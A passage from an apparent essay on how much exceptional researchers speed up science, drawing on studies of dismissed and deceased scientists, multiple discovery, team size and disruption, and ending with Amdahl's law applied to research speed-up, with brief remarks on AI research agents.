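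The departments themselves declined for decades. Waldinger told Clarivate that the dismissals "effectively killed departments, even in the very long run". In *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), he compared the effects of the dismissals with those of the Allied bombing of university buildings during the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, but only temporarily.

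Departments could decline even though the colleagues who stayed kept up their own output, because they lost both the dismissed scientists' work and their ability to attract others. Losing stars did much more damage than losing ordinary scientists. Waldinger's explanation is that stars are the main reason other successful scientists join a department, so a department that lost its stars hired weaker people, who in turn attracted weaker people.

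The comparison with bombing doesn't show that scientists are always four times as important as equipment, because a tenth of the staff and a tenth of the buildings may cost very different amounts to replace, and a laboratory that relies on one large machine may be unable to work without it. *The returns to physical capital* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) quotes Louis Pasteur's remark that scientists without laboratories are "soldiers without arms". But some recent evidence supports Waldinger. Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), in *War and Science in Ukraine*, conclude from new data that the loss of scientists was the main reason Ukrainian research output fell after the war began, and that damage to physical capital is easier to repair.

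Effects on departments also can't be treated as effects on whole fields. A death ends a person's work, but a dismissed physicist may continue it in another country. Many of the scientists Germany dismissed did so, and departments elsewhere gained some of what German departments lost.

### Arrivals in the United States

Some of the dismissed chemists moved to the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), by Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger, compared American patents in the émigrés' areas of chemistry with those in areas where other German chemists worked. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' areas relative to the others.

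The émigrés may have chosen areas that were about to grow in America anyway, which could explain this result. To check this, the researchers also used the areas in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they could not have been choosing with the American market in mind, and still found a substantial increase. It came mainly from inventors who were new to these areas, while those already working there did not become more productive.

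The arrival of Soviet mathematicians had a worse effect on their American colleagues. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked largely apart and came to specialise in different topics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, hundreds of Soviet mathematicians, many of them very accomplished, moved to the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared Americans who worked on topics where the Soviets were strong with those who worked on other topics.

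The Americans who faced this competition published less after 1992. They also became more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper. The newcomers' papers made up for this decline, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the newcomers greatly increased the total output of American mathematics.

### Why the results differ

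These results seem to disagree about whether outstanding people help or hurt those around them. Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different groups. Students and coauthors can use a star's ideas directly, so they lose out when the star disappears, while outsiders and competitors may have more room to work. The same death can have both effects, as in the subfields where collaborators published a fifth less and everyone else published more.

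A newcomer's effect on a field's output also depends on whether new posts are available. Suppose each mathematician in a country produces 1 unit of work a year. A newcomer who produces 4 units adds 4 to the total if the country creates a new post, but only 3 if the newcomer takes the post of someone who then leaves mathematics. And if journals print a fixed number of papers, the number of published papers does not rise, even if the papers get better. So the lack of growth in American mathematics may be partly due to limited posts and journal space, and may not mean that the Soviet mathematicians had little to offer.

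Industrial chemistry had fewer such limits. A company that saw a profitable new area could hire people to work in it, and one company's patent didn't prevent a competitor from patenting a different invention. This is probably part of why émigré chemists attracted new inventors while émigré mathematicians displaced existing researchers. But the 31% rise is relative to other areas of chemistry, and some of the new inventors may have moved from those areas, just as researchers moved from elsewhere into subfields whose stars had died. If so, the 31% figure would overstate the gain to chemistry as a whole.

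The émigré chemists drew people into their areas, while the American life scientists seem to have kept people out of theirs. This difference is harder to explain. One plausible reason is that the chemists brought knowledge that was scarce in America, which opened up work that others could join. The life scientists already led very small subfields, and an outsider would have had to compete with them. If this is right, the same person could attract newcomers early in a field's life and deter them later.

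### From publications to the pace of discovery

All of these studies compare people or subfields exposed to a change with others that were not, so they detect local effects well but are poor at detecting effects that reach both groups. If a star died before inventing a technique that every biologist would have used, the loss would slow the comparison subfields too, and the difference between the groups would not reveal it. The most valuable discoveries are often of this kind, so the studies may miss much of what the very best researchers contribute.

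The studies of deaths also measure only what happened after a career was cut short. The star's published ideas remained available, and coauthors had already learned from the star. Measuring a star's full contribution would require comparing the field with a version in which the star had never worked in it. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge in *Superstar Extinction* that they can think of no experiment, natural or otherwise, that would allow this comparison.

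These counts of papers and patents, like the citation totals of individual scientists, don't measure how long a discovery was delayed, since someone else may already have been close to it. So an 8% fall in coauthors' output or a 5% rise in a subfield's papers doesn't mean that progress in that field or subfield changed by the same percentage.

Finally, none of these researchers was far better than every colleague. When one of the 112 stars died, more than 10,000 others from the same elite group remained, and some of them could presumably have taken the field in an equally good direction. When a more-cited star died, coauthors lost more, and outsiders entered the star's subfield in greater numbers. If both effects kept growing with ability, a researcher far above everyone else would be worth more to close collaborators but would also discourage more independent work. The data don't show which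 effect would be larger.

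## How much does it matter how many others are working on the problem?

How much a field loses when its best researcher leaves depends on who else could have found the same results. A simple model makes this precise. Suppose each researcher working on a problem has a constant chance of solving it in any given year, whatever they have already tried. Someone with a rate of 1 in 100 per year would take 100 years on average if they worked alone. If several people work independently, their rates add up:

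expected wait = 1 / (sum of everyone's rates)

Now add a star who works ten times as fast as each of the others, and who would therefore take 10 years alone.

| Other researchers | Expected wait with the star | Expected wait without the star | How many times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 years | 50 years | 6 |
| 200 | 5.7 months | 6 months | 1.05 |

If the star works *k* times as fast as each of *n* other researchers, losing the star makes the wait 1 + *k*/*n* times as long. The same star saves about 42 years in the small field and about nine days in the large one.

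In the small field, the star would solve the problem first about 83% of the time, compared with 5% in the large one. Even when the star came first in the large field, the others would have needed only another six months on average.

This applies the sum rule to a single result. Treating 200 people as 200 separate attempts overestimates their contribution if they all have the same training and try the same approaches, because each added researcher then contributes less than the last.

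### Results that only a few people can reach

The waiting-time model assumes that anyone would solve the problem eventually. But some results may be beyond everyone below some level of ability, however long they work. If none of a thousand people could ever think of a proof's central idea, each of them has a rate of zero, and the group won't find the proof.

Only people above the threshold then count as "others" in the formula. If all 200 colleagues in the large field are above it, losing the star makes the wait 1.05 times as long, as before. If only two are, the wait becomes 6 times as long. If none are, the field depends entirely on the star, despite its size. Without the star, the result never arrives, even if the field hires 2,000 more people below the threshold.

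In practice the wait would probably end eventually, because new people enter the field and better tools make old problems easier. Suppose somebody as able as the star comes along once every 30 years on average. Without the star, the result would take roughly 40 years instead of 10. The delay would depend mainly on how rare such people are, and hardly at all on how many others work in the field.

Merton's view of genius fits the waiting-time model. He called a scientific genius the "functional equivalent" of a considerable array of other scientists with varying talent. If the genius's discoveries had remained unknown, he argued, others would eventually have made them, although no single person would have made them all. If there is a threshold, no such array exists for the hardest results. Merton left room for this possibility by admitting that nobody knew how many scientists, or how competent,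 had to work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time.

### How often people make the same discovery

The usual evidence that researchers are replaceable is that several people often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such discoveries. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for examples between 1420 and 1901. At least six men, for instance, claimed to have independently applied electricity to railways, and Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once people had railways and electric motors. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions don't depend on any single inventor and are inevitable once the preconditions are in place.

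But a list of multiples can't show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made. Clancy reviewed studies that tried to estimate the rate in *How common is independent discovery?* In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, and 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. Only 1.2% said it had already happened with their current project. Since the average project was presumably about half finished when surveyed, Clancy estimates that researchers are beaten to a result on about 2.5% of projects.

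The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar figure in structural biology. Biologists who work out the shape of a protein usually deposit it in a shared database before they publish, and the database keeps it confidential until then. This let Hill and Stein see when two teams had independently worked on the same or closely related proteins, as happened for 2.9% of proteins. The rate seems to be far lower for patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the American patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the patents from roughly the same period.

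Clancy then applies these rates to a discovery whose author gives up. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of making it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody makes it in the next 20 years. In the waiting-time model, a rate of 2.5% a year means an average delay of 40 years.

These figures describe a typical paper, and most papers don't matter much. More people work on problems that look important. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Clancy supposes that someone else has a 10% chance each year of making an important discovery. The chance that nobody else makes it within 20 years then falls to 12%, and the average delay falls to ten years.

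Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, found much higher rates among famous inventions. He started with about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970, whether or not they had more than one inventor, which avoids the main flaw in Ogburn and Thomas's list. For 105 of them (55%), he found that at least one other person had described a workable version, seriously tried to build one or succeeded. 72 of them (38%) had more than one success or near-success. He tried to exclude copies, such as the vulcanised rubber that Thomas Hancock developed after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's, but it is often hard to tell whether an inventor knew about a rival's work.

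Clancy and Potter disagree about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Clancy thinks these are the fragile ones, because few people work on them and it may be a long time before anyone else finds them. Potter replies that his list includes some inventions of this kind and still contains many multiples. He concedes that this is weak evidence, because he did not separate these inventions from those recognised as important from the start.

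### From "found twice" to "nobody is needed"

Even a high rate of multiples doesn't prove that discoveries were inevitable. The psychologist Simonton gives chance the main role in scientific creativity, with individual genius and the spirit of the times raising or lowering the odds. In the simplest chance model, many people each have a small probability of finding a given result before news of it spreads. If the average number of finders is μ, the probability that exactly *n* people find it is

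μⁿ*e*^(−μ) / *n*!

which is known as the Poisson distribution. The table gives the outcome for three values of μ.

| Average number of finders (μ) | Results nobody finds | Results one person finds | Results several people find | Multiples as a share of all discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

If each result within reach has one finder on average, 42% of discoveries are multiples, close to the 38% that Potter found for major inventions. Yet nobody finds 37% of the results within reach. If one star accounts for half of that average, removing the star raises the share of missed results from 37% to 61%. So an individual can matter a great deal even in a field where multiples are common.

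Nobody can observe how many results a field has missed, and the estimate depends heavily on the model. Simulations that allow for ideas running out, or for researchers hearing about each other's successes and failures, can produce the same pattern of multiples with a different number of missed results. But every list of discoveries, including Potter's, contains only results that somebody found, so it makes discovery look more inevitable than it was.

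It also matters who made the discoveries. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus independently, which shows that Leibniz could replace Newton, but not that a hundred ordinary mathematicians could have replaced them both. Counting failed attempts as multiples makes this problem worse. Potter includes the process for making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen because Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the leading chemists of his time, also tried high pressure and metal catalysts. Ostwald failed, and only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch made the process work. This is evidence that more than one chemist could reach the right idea, but also that the idea alone was not enough.

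On the other hand, the low rates of multiple discovery in ordinary science may understate how many results other people would have found within a decade or two. Once someone publishes a result, the people most likely to have found it independently usually hear about it and stop looking, so a multiple appears in the record only when the second person was already close.

### When news doesn't travel

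Hidden discoveries provide a better test than a list of multiples, because we can start with one person's work and see how much of it others repeated. The eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish left many of his results unpublished, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that other people later made the same discoveries without knowing of his work. Merton used this as evidence that the characteristics of an individual mind can't explain scientific discovery. But some of Cavendish's results were decades old by the time others repeated them, so science may still have lost a lot of time.

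Wars have hidden discoveries on a much larger scale. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and international conferences largely stopped. The share of citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85%. Paper titles show that the two sides' topics drifted further apart in each year of the war. We would expect the topics to have stayed similar if discoveries were simply the next step from shared knowledge.

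The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for far longer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact became easier around 1990, he asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems. American mathematics had many able people, but that didn't ensure that any of them would find what the Soviets had found.

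These comparisons suggest that the details of what a field discovers depend on who works in it and what they choose to study. They don't give an exact delay, since the two sides were never completely isolated and their research may have diverged because their governments had different goals.

### Discoveries that waited

The time it took to make a discovery can be a misleading guide to how much the discoverer sped it up. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, who worked for different companies, both filed for patents on integrated circuits in 1959. If either man had not worked on it, the world would probably still have had the integrated circuit within months of when it did.

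The transistor seems to have taken much longer. Bell Labs applied for a patent in 1948, but the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed one for a similar device in 1926. According to Potter, Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working version with the materials of his day. The transistor depended on better materials, so a more brilliant inventor in 1926 might have sped it up very little.

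The maser, a forerunner of the laser that amplifies microwaves, is a better candidate for a discovery that needed one person's insight, but the absence of the physicist Charles Townes might have delayed it by only a few years. The blog (Roughly) Daily cites the historian Joan Bromberg's observation that the necessary science and technology existed for decades before Townes thought of combining them, which suggests that the idea was hard to see. But two Soviet physicists, Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov, developed the same principle independently and shared the 1964 Nobel Prize in Physics with him.

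Mathematics offers cleaner cases, because a proof needs no new materials. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers that differ by less than 70 million. Nobody had proved this before for any fixed distance, however large. Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had come very close in 2005, but experts had since failed to complete the last step.

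About eight years passed, then, before Zhang solved the problem. In November 2013 James Maynard, who had only recently finished his doctorate, published a different proof that reduced the distance to 600 and did not rely on Zhang's main advance. Terence Tao found much the same method independently at about the same time. Zhang's success may have encouraged others to try again, so it is hard to know how long they would have taken without him. Still, at least two other people were able to solve the problem, so a strict threshold at Zhang's level is unlikely. The same doubt applies when an AI system solves a neglected mathematical problem, since the problem may have remained unsolved because few people had worked on it rather than because it required greater ability.

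### Do the modest contributions matter?

A related dispute is whether science needs researchers other than its stars at all. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had progressed largely through the work of mediocre people. The claim that progress depends on many modest contributions is now called the Ortega hypothesis. The rival Newton hypothesis, named after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, is that important work depends mainly on earlier important work by a few people.

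In *The Ortega Hypothesis*, Cole and Cole (1972) examined which papers university physicists cited. They concluded that relatively few physicists produce the work on which later discoveries build, and that even minor papers draw disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists. According to their figures, as reported in The Spectator (1972), 80% of the papers published in *Physical Review* in 1962 were cited at most four times in 1966, and 47% were cited at most once. Critics later argued that the citation data were faulty and that the conclusion was an artefact of the method.

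Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) ran a much larger test in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*. They looked up the later citations of roughly 9.8 million references in about 868,000 papers published in 2003. If the Ortega hypothesis were right, they reasoned, highly cited papers and ordinary papers would refer equally often to work of medium impact. They found that highly cited papers referred more often to other highly cited papers (those in the top 1%) than ordinary papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences, but much smaller in the physical and social sciences.

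To check whether authors were simply citing papers that were already famous, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new for anyone to know how often others would cite them. The results hardly changed.

This is good evidence that influential papers are connected, but it is a weak test of whether science could do without the rest. In the life and health sciences, a little over 20% of the references were to papers in the top 1%, so nearly 80% were to other papers. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that even top papers cite a good deal of medium-impact work, and that nobody knows whether their authors could have succeeded without it. Citations also miss many of the contributions Ortega had in mind, such as technical help in experiments.

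Bornmann and colleagues nevertheless suggest that funders might do best to concentrate limited money on scientists who have already published highly cited work, especially in the life and health sciences. Merton had warned against a similar idea of efficiency. He argued that if funders support only one or two attempts at a problem to avoid duplication, a discovery that had looked inevitable may not happen for a long time. He also thought duplicate discoveries were useful because they help confirm a result and make other scientists less likely to overlook it.

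The waiting-time model supports Merton if ordinary researchers can solve the problem. In the field with 200 of them and one star, losing any one of the 200 would delay the result by less than a day, but losing all 200 would raise the expected wait from about six months to 10 years. Together they contribute far more than the star, even though each is almost perfectly replaceable. If none of the 200 can solve the problem, however, only the star is worth funding.

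## When do large teams do better than exceptional individuals?

The waiting-time model assumes that researchers each try to solve a problem on their own, but most scientists now work in teams. According to *The Science of Collaboration*, 90% of science and engineering publications have more than one author. An outstanding researcher may achieve more in a team than alone, because colleagues carry out the researcher's ideas, or may achieve less, because the result also depends on what the colleagues can do.

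*The Increasing Dominance of Teams in the Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) traces the growth of teams using 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million American patents. The average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000. The paper also gives the ratio of average citations for team papers to average citations for solo papers in the same field. In the last two columns, a ratio above 1 means that team papers were cited more on average.

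| Field | Team papers, start | Team papers, end | Citation ratio, start | Citation ratio, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 57% | 87% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Biology | 55% | 90% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Mathematics | 19% | 57% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Economics | 9% | 52% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| History | 5% | 7% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Philosophy | 5% | 5% | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The data run from the late 1950s to 2000 for the first four fields, and from the late 1970s to 2000 for history and philosophy. Solo work lasted longest in the humanities, where single authors were still writing more than 90% of papers. Mathematicians and economists shifted to teams later than biologists, but then did so quickly.

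In the 1950s, solo authors in science and engineering were more likely than teams to write the most highly cited papers. By the late 1990s, a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations. Self-citation explains little of teams' advantage, even though teams have more members who can cite their own work. Excluding self-citations lowers the ratio in biology only from 2.3 to 2.1.

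In biology, team papers received 2.3 times as many citations as solo papers but had about 4.3 authors on average, so they received only about half as many citations per author. In mathematics, they received about two thirds as many. This doesn't show that teams waste effort, because coauthors may each spend less time on a paper than a solo author would. But the evidence for teams is stronger for exceptional papers, where the factor of 6.3 exceeds the size of a typical team, than for total output. Some of the advantage may also come from who forms teams, since scientists with good ideas and large grants may find it easier to attract collaborators.

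### Why knowledge pushes researchers into teams

Expensive equipment can't be the main reason for the growth of teams in mathematics or economics. The number of researchers in each field grew too, but Wuchty and colleagues estimate that this explains at most 9% of the increase in team size in science and engineering. One of them, Benjamin Jones, gives a more general explanation in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2009).

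The explanation starts from the fact that knowledge accumulates while human lifetimes and reading speeds hardly change. In *As Science Evolves*, Jones supposes that the world contains *N* papers and that one person has time to learn *Q* of them. The share of knowledge that person holds is then

*s* = *Q* / *N*

and it shrinks at the same rate as *N* grows. If the literature grew by 4% a year, for example, the share would halve about every 17 years.

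Researchers can respond by studying for longer, so they start inventing later and have fewer years left for it. They can also learn a narrower subject. But many problems span several subjects, so narrow experts need colleagues who know the others, and teams grow. Jones (2005) tested six predictions of this model on data about individual inventors and found evidence consistent with all six. Cheaper communication and changing customs about who counts as an author probably also contributed to larger teams.

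A mind that held every specialism would remove this reason for teams. It could combine what several experts know without them having to explain it to each other, and see connections that no single expert would notice. If Jones is right, such a mind would add most to problems that span several specialisms and least to those where one person can still learn everything they need. Teams should also shrink first in fields like mathematics, where people collaborate mainly to pool knowledge rather than to run equipment.

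Even a system that knew every result in every specialism would lack some expertise, because people never write it down. An experienced biologist, for example, may notice that a cell culture looks wrong without being able to say how. The system could also lack research taste and choose poor problems.

Teams also exist because there is a lot of work to do, and AI may affect that need differently. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models a laboratory whose leader supplies judgement while the other members carry out the work. Cheaper AI lets the leader start more projects, which creates work for members, but AI also takes over some of their tasks. In Fourie's main example, AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs. Teams then grow until AI does about 93% of the tasks and shrink after that, so they never shrink if people must do more than about 7%.

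Fourie found no detectable effect of AI on team size through 2025. This is weak evidence against the model, because few researchers used AI agents before the end of that year. He expects teams in number theory, algebra and theoretical computer science to stop growing around 2028 if researchers in these fields eventually adopt AI for almost everything it can do. If adoption levels off between 80% and 100%, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that teams ever start to shrink.

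### How abilities combine within a team

Larger teams write more highly cited papers, but that doesn't tell us how much the best member contributes. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones studied this in *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention* (2019). They compared how the same people's papers and patents performed when they worked alone and with different partners, and looked for the kind of average that best predicted a team's result from its members' individual records. For a team of *n* people with individual records *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the average has the form

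impact = *B* × [(*a*₁^ρ + … + *a*ₙ^ρ) / *n*]^(1/ρ)

where *B* adjusts for the size of the team. The number ρ determines whose record counts most. At ρ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, in which everyone counts equally. As ρ rises, the result moves towards the best member's record, and as it falls, towards the weakest member's.

The table shows what this means for an invented pair, ignoring *B*. One member's papers usually get 10 citations. The other member is a star whose papers usually get 100 citations in the first column and 1,000 in the second.

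| Combining rule | Star at 100 | Star at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best member | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary average (ρ = 1) | 55 | 505 |
| Geometric mean (ρ = 0) | 32 | 100 |
| Harmonic mean (ρ = −1) | 18 | 20 |
| Weakest member | 10 | 10 |

Ahmadpoor and Jones found that a team's impact is usually closer to the records of its lower-impact members. This puts ρ below 1, so the combining rule lies between the ordinary average and the weakest member. The exact rule matters a lot when one member is outstanding. If a star who is already about ten times as good as their partner becomes ten times better still, the pair's impact roughly triples under the geometric mean but rises by only about 9% under the harmonic mean. Under either rule, the star gains a lot from finding a better partner.

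This is the most direct evidence on the combining rule, but it applies only to people who write a paper or patent together. A star may give less promising projects to students, which would make weak coauthors look more harmful than they are. The estimates also leave out ideas that spread without collaboration, such as a published proof that helps people its author has never met. If a weak partner limits a human star because the star can't do the partner's share of the work, a researcher who could do every share well would be less limited.

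### Do small teams have the more original ideas?

A paper that refines a known idea can receive as many citations as one that opens a new subject. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) tried to separate the two in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, which they published in *Nature* in 2019. They used the disruption index, which depends on what later papers cite. Let *F* be the number of later papers that cite the paper in question but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The index is

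*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

and runs from −1 to 1. With *F* = 60, *B* = 20 and *R* = 20, for example, *D* is 0.4. A high value suggests that the paper displaced the work it drew on. A negative value suggests that it developed that work, because later authors continued to cite the two together.

Wu and colleagues found that measured disruption fell steadily as teams grew, across more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Ten-person teams were 50% more likely to write a highly cited paper, but very unlikely to write a highly disruptive one. Small teams drew more on older and less popular work, and other scientists took longer to notice their papers. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when the researchers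 compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes, after allowing for subject, so most of it doesn't come from different people choosing different kinds of team.

*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, October 2026) disputes the finding that smaller teams are more disruptive. Larger teams cite more references, so a later paper that cites their work is more likely to cite at least one of those references too. That makes it a *B* paper instead of an *F* paper, which lowers the index regardless of what the work achieved. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of all sizes had lists of similar length, larger teams scored higher.

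They also proposed a new measure, which applies the same formula to one reference at a time and averages the results. This measure rose from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested it on six collections of recognised breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize papers, and it ranked a random breakthrough above a random ordinary paper 94–98% of the time, compared with 26–79% for the original index.

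Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Their main example is a 1995 paper reporting a sodium Bose–Einstein condensate (a state of matter that forms near absolute zero). Another team had made one from rubidium a few months earlier, so the sodium paper extended a discovery rather than displacing it. It scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on the new measure. Of 511 Nobel Prize papers, 107 scored below zero on the original index, and all but one of these scored above zero on the new measure.

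A famous paper gets a high average score on the new measure almost automatically, because most of its references have few citations. If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100, at most 100 later papers can cite both. The score for that reference is then at least (900 − 100) / 1,000, or 0.8, even if everyone who cites the reference also cites the paper. This would help the measure pick out prize-winning papers, but it could also make large teams look more disruptive just because their papers get more citations.

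When Lin and colleagues compared papers with the same number of references, teams were still more likely than solo authors to write papers in the most developmental 5%, especially teams of ten or more. This is good evidence that large teams do more developing, but they could also do more disrupting, so the original claim about small teams is unsettled. Even if it is right, it is about how many authors a paper has, not how able they are. Most solo authors are not exceptional researchers, and many exceptional researchers lead large teams.

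### Work that needs many people and work that needs one idea

Some projects are too large for one person. The Human Genome Project needed about 20 research centres in six countries to read roughly three billion letters of DNA, and thousands of physicists and engineers built and ran the detectors that found the Higgs boson. When the methods are fixed, such projects come close to following the sum rule, because each additional laboratory can, for example, read another stretch of DNA. A brilliant biologist who only operated a sequencing machine would add little more than any other operator.

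But a good idea can reduce the work a project requires. The private company Celera started on the human genome in 1998, eight years after the public project, and had a draft by 2000. It read short random fragments and assembled them by computer, with help from the public project's data. Choosing the method is a small part of the labour but can save much of the rest, so even a very large project may depend heavily on the judgement of a few people.

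Research on gravitational waves needed both an exceptional individual and a large team. Albert Einstein predicted the waves in 1916 in a paper he wrote alone. Nobody detected one directly until 2015, and the paper announcing the detection had about a thousand authors. A second Einstein in 1920 could hardly have brought the detection forward by decades without much better instruments. However, a project may need a large instrument but only a small team to interpret its data. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) compares telescope access to start-up incubators because it lets small teams try out ideas.

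Crowds have competed well against exceptional individuals in two public chess games. In 1999 the world champion Garry Kasparov played "the World", more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. They had a day for each move, could discuss it in public, and received suggestions from several strong young players. The game was close for a long time, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. In 2025 about 143,000 people forced a draw against Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, in a version of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces.

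An average voter would lose to either champion almost every time, so the crowds did much better than their average member. They could do this because good players could explain their ideas and enough voters could recognise a good explanation. But two games are very little evidence, and a few voters could have affected the 2025 game by secretly using chess programs, which now play far better than Carlsen.

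Research suits a crowd better than chess does in one way, because a field can try fifty approaches and keep the one that works, while the World had to agree on one move. But a choice of research direction can take years to check, and researchers can't see the whole board or find out fairly soon who has won, as chess players can.

### The case for many different minds

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that deep breakthroughs are more likely to come from diverse groups of AI agents than from one superintelligent agent, largely because a group can try many approaches. On hard problems, it argues, many promising approaches lead nowhere, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones will. A researcher's training and habits make some of these dead ends especially attractive. A colleague with different habits may be no better overall but will get stuck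 in different places.

Part of the case for large teams is a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page proved in 2004. It can be pictured as a group of people looking for the highest point of a landscape in fog. Each person knows certain kinds of step and stops when none of them leads upwards. The group then continues from the highest point anyone has reached. If for every false summit somebody knows a step that leads higher, a large enough random group will almost certainly reach the top. A group of the best individual searchers may fail, because the best people in a very large pool tend to search in the same way and stop at the same false summits.

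Diversity also protects a field from agreeing too early. For much of the twentieth century, most doctors thought that stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept considering bacteria, and by 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren had strong evidence for a bacterial cause. Singer and Garzino Demo add that some members of a community can be cautious while others are bold, whereas a single investigator has to trade caution off against boldness. Disagreement among people also creates friction and delay, but disagreement among AI agents could add little beyond the cost of running them.

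Suppose five researchers each have a 20% chance of solving a problem, and their failures are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67%, so together they do better than a single researcher with a 50% chance. If all five think alike and fail together, their chance is only 20%.

However, the comparison gives the better researcher only one attempt. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would raise that researcher's overall chance to 97%. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that even the best searcher sometimes gets stuck, without specifying how often. The historical cases don't rule it out either, because the individuals who missed what communities found were not superhuman.

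The main reply to Singer and Garzino Demo is therefore that one system could contain the diversity. Their own proposals partly support this. They suggest giving several agents the same underlying model but different roles, such as economist and political theorist, and say such a team can gain the benefits of different approaches. A capable system could assign itself these roles, pursue the unpopular hypothesis alongside the popular one, and use experiments to decide between them.

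Singer and Garzino Demo answer that a model's internal critics share the gaps in its training. If the model has never learned about a chemical reaction, asking it to play devil's advocate usually won't reveal the omission, so they also want agents with different training data and designs. An experiment can expose a shared mistake, but only if some agent proposes it. Their reply therefore depends heavily on how similarly copies of one AI reason.

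Suppose there is a 20% chance that a shared blind spot defeats all of the better researcher's attempts, and each attempt still has a 50% chance of success overall. At least one of five attempts then succeeds about 79% of the time, and more attempts can't raise this above 80%. Five ordinary researchers are still worse, at 67%, but ten would be better, at 89%. Adding the five ordinary researchers to the better researcher's five attempts would raise the chance of success from 79% to 93%, provided they didn't share the blind spot.

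## What limits the speed-up from even a perfect researcher?

A researcher with no blind spots at all would still have to wait for cells to grow, telescopes to become free and computers to finish. A rule from computer science, Amdahl's law, gives the cost of this waiting. If one part of the work takes up a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

speed-up factor = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

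However large *s* becomes, the factor stays below 1/(1 − *p*), because the rest of the work takes as long as before.

In a hypothetical 100-week programme, researchers spend 40 weeks thinking and 60 waiting for experiments. They run the experiments one after another and spend all their thinking time planning them and interpreting the results.

| Researcher | Weeks thinking | Weeks waiting | Speed-up factor |
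|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 60 | 1 |
| Thinks 10 times as fast | 4 | 60 | 1.56 |
| Thinks instantly | 0 | 60 | 1.67 |
| Chooses experiments three times as informative | 13 | 20 | 3 |
| Does both | 0 | 20 | 5 |

The researcher with better judgement needs only a third as many experiments. This threefold improvement saves more time than the fast thinker would save by thinking infinitely fast. Better judgement reduces the remaining time to 20 weeks, though Amdahl's law still applies to those weeks.

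Some experiments may be unavoidable, however good the researcher's judgement. If they take 10 weeks in a programme that would otherwise take 100, the speed-up cannot exceed a factor of 10. Running fewer experiments also saves much time only if they would have run in sequence or queued for the same equipment. If a laboratory runs 30 experiments side by side, cutting them to 10 saves money but hardly any time.

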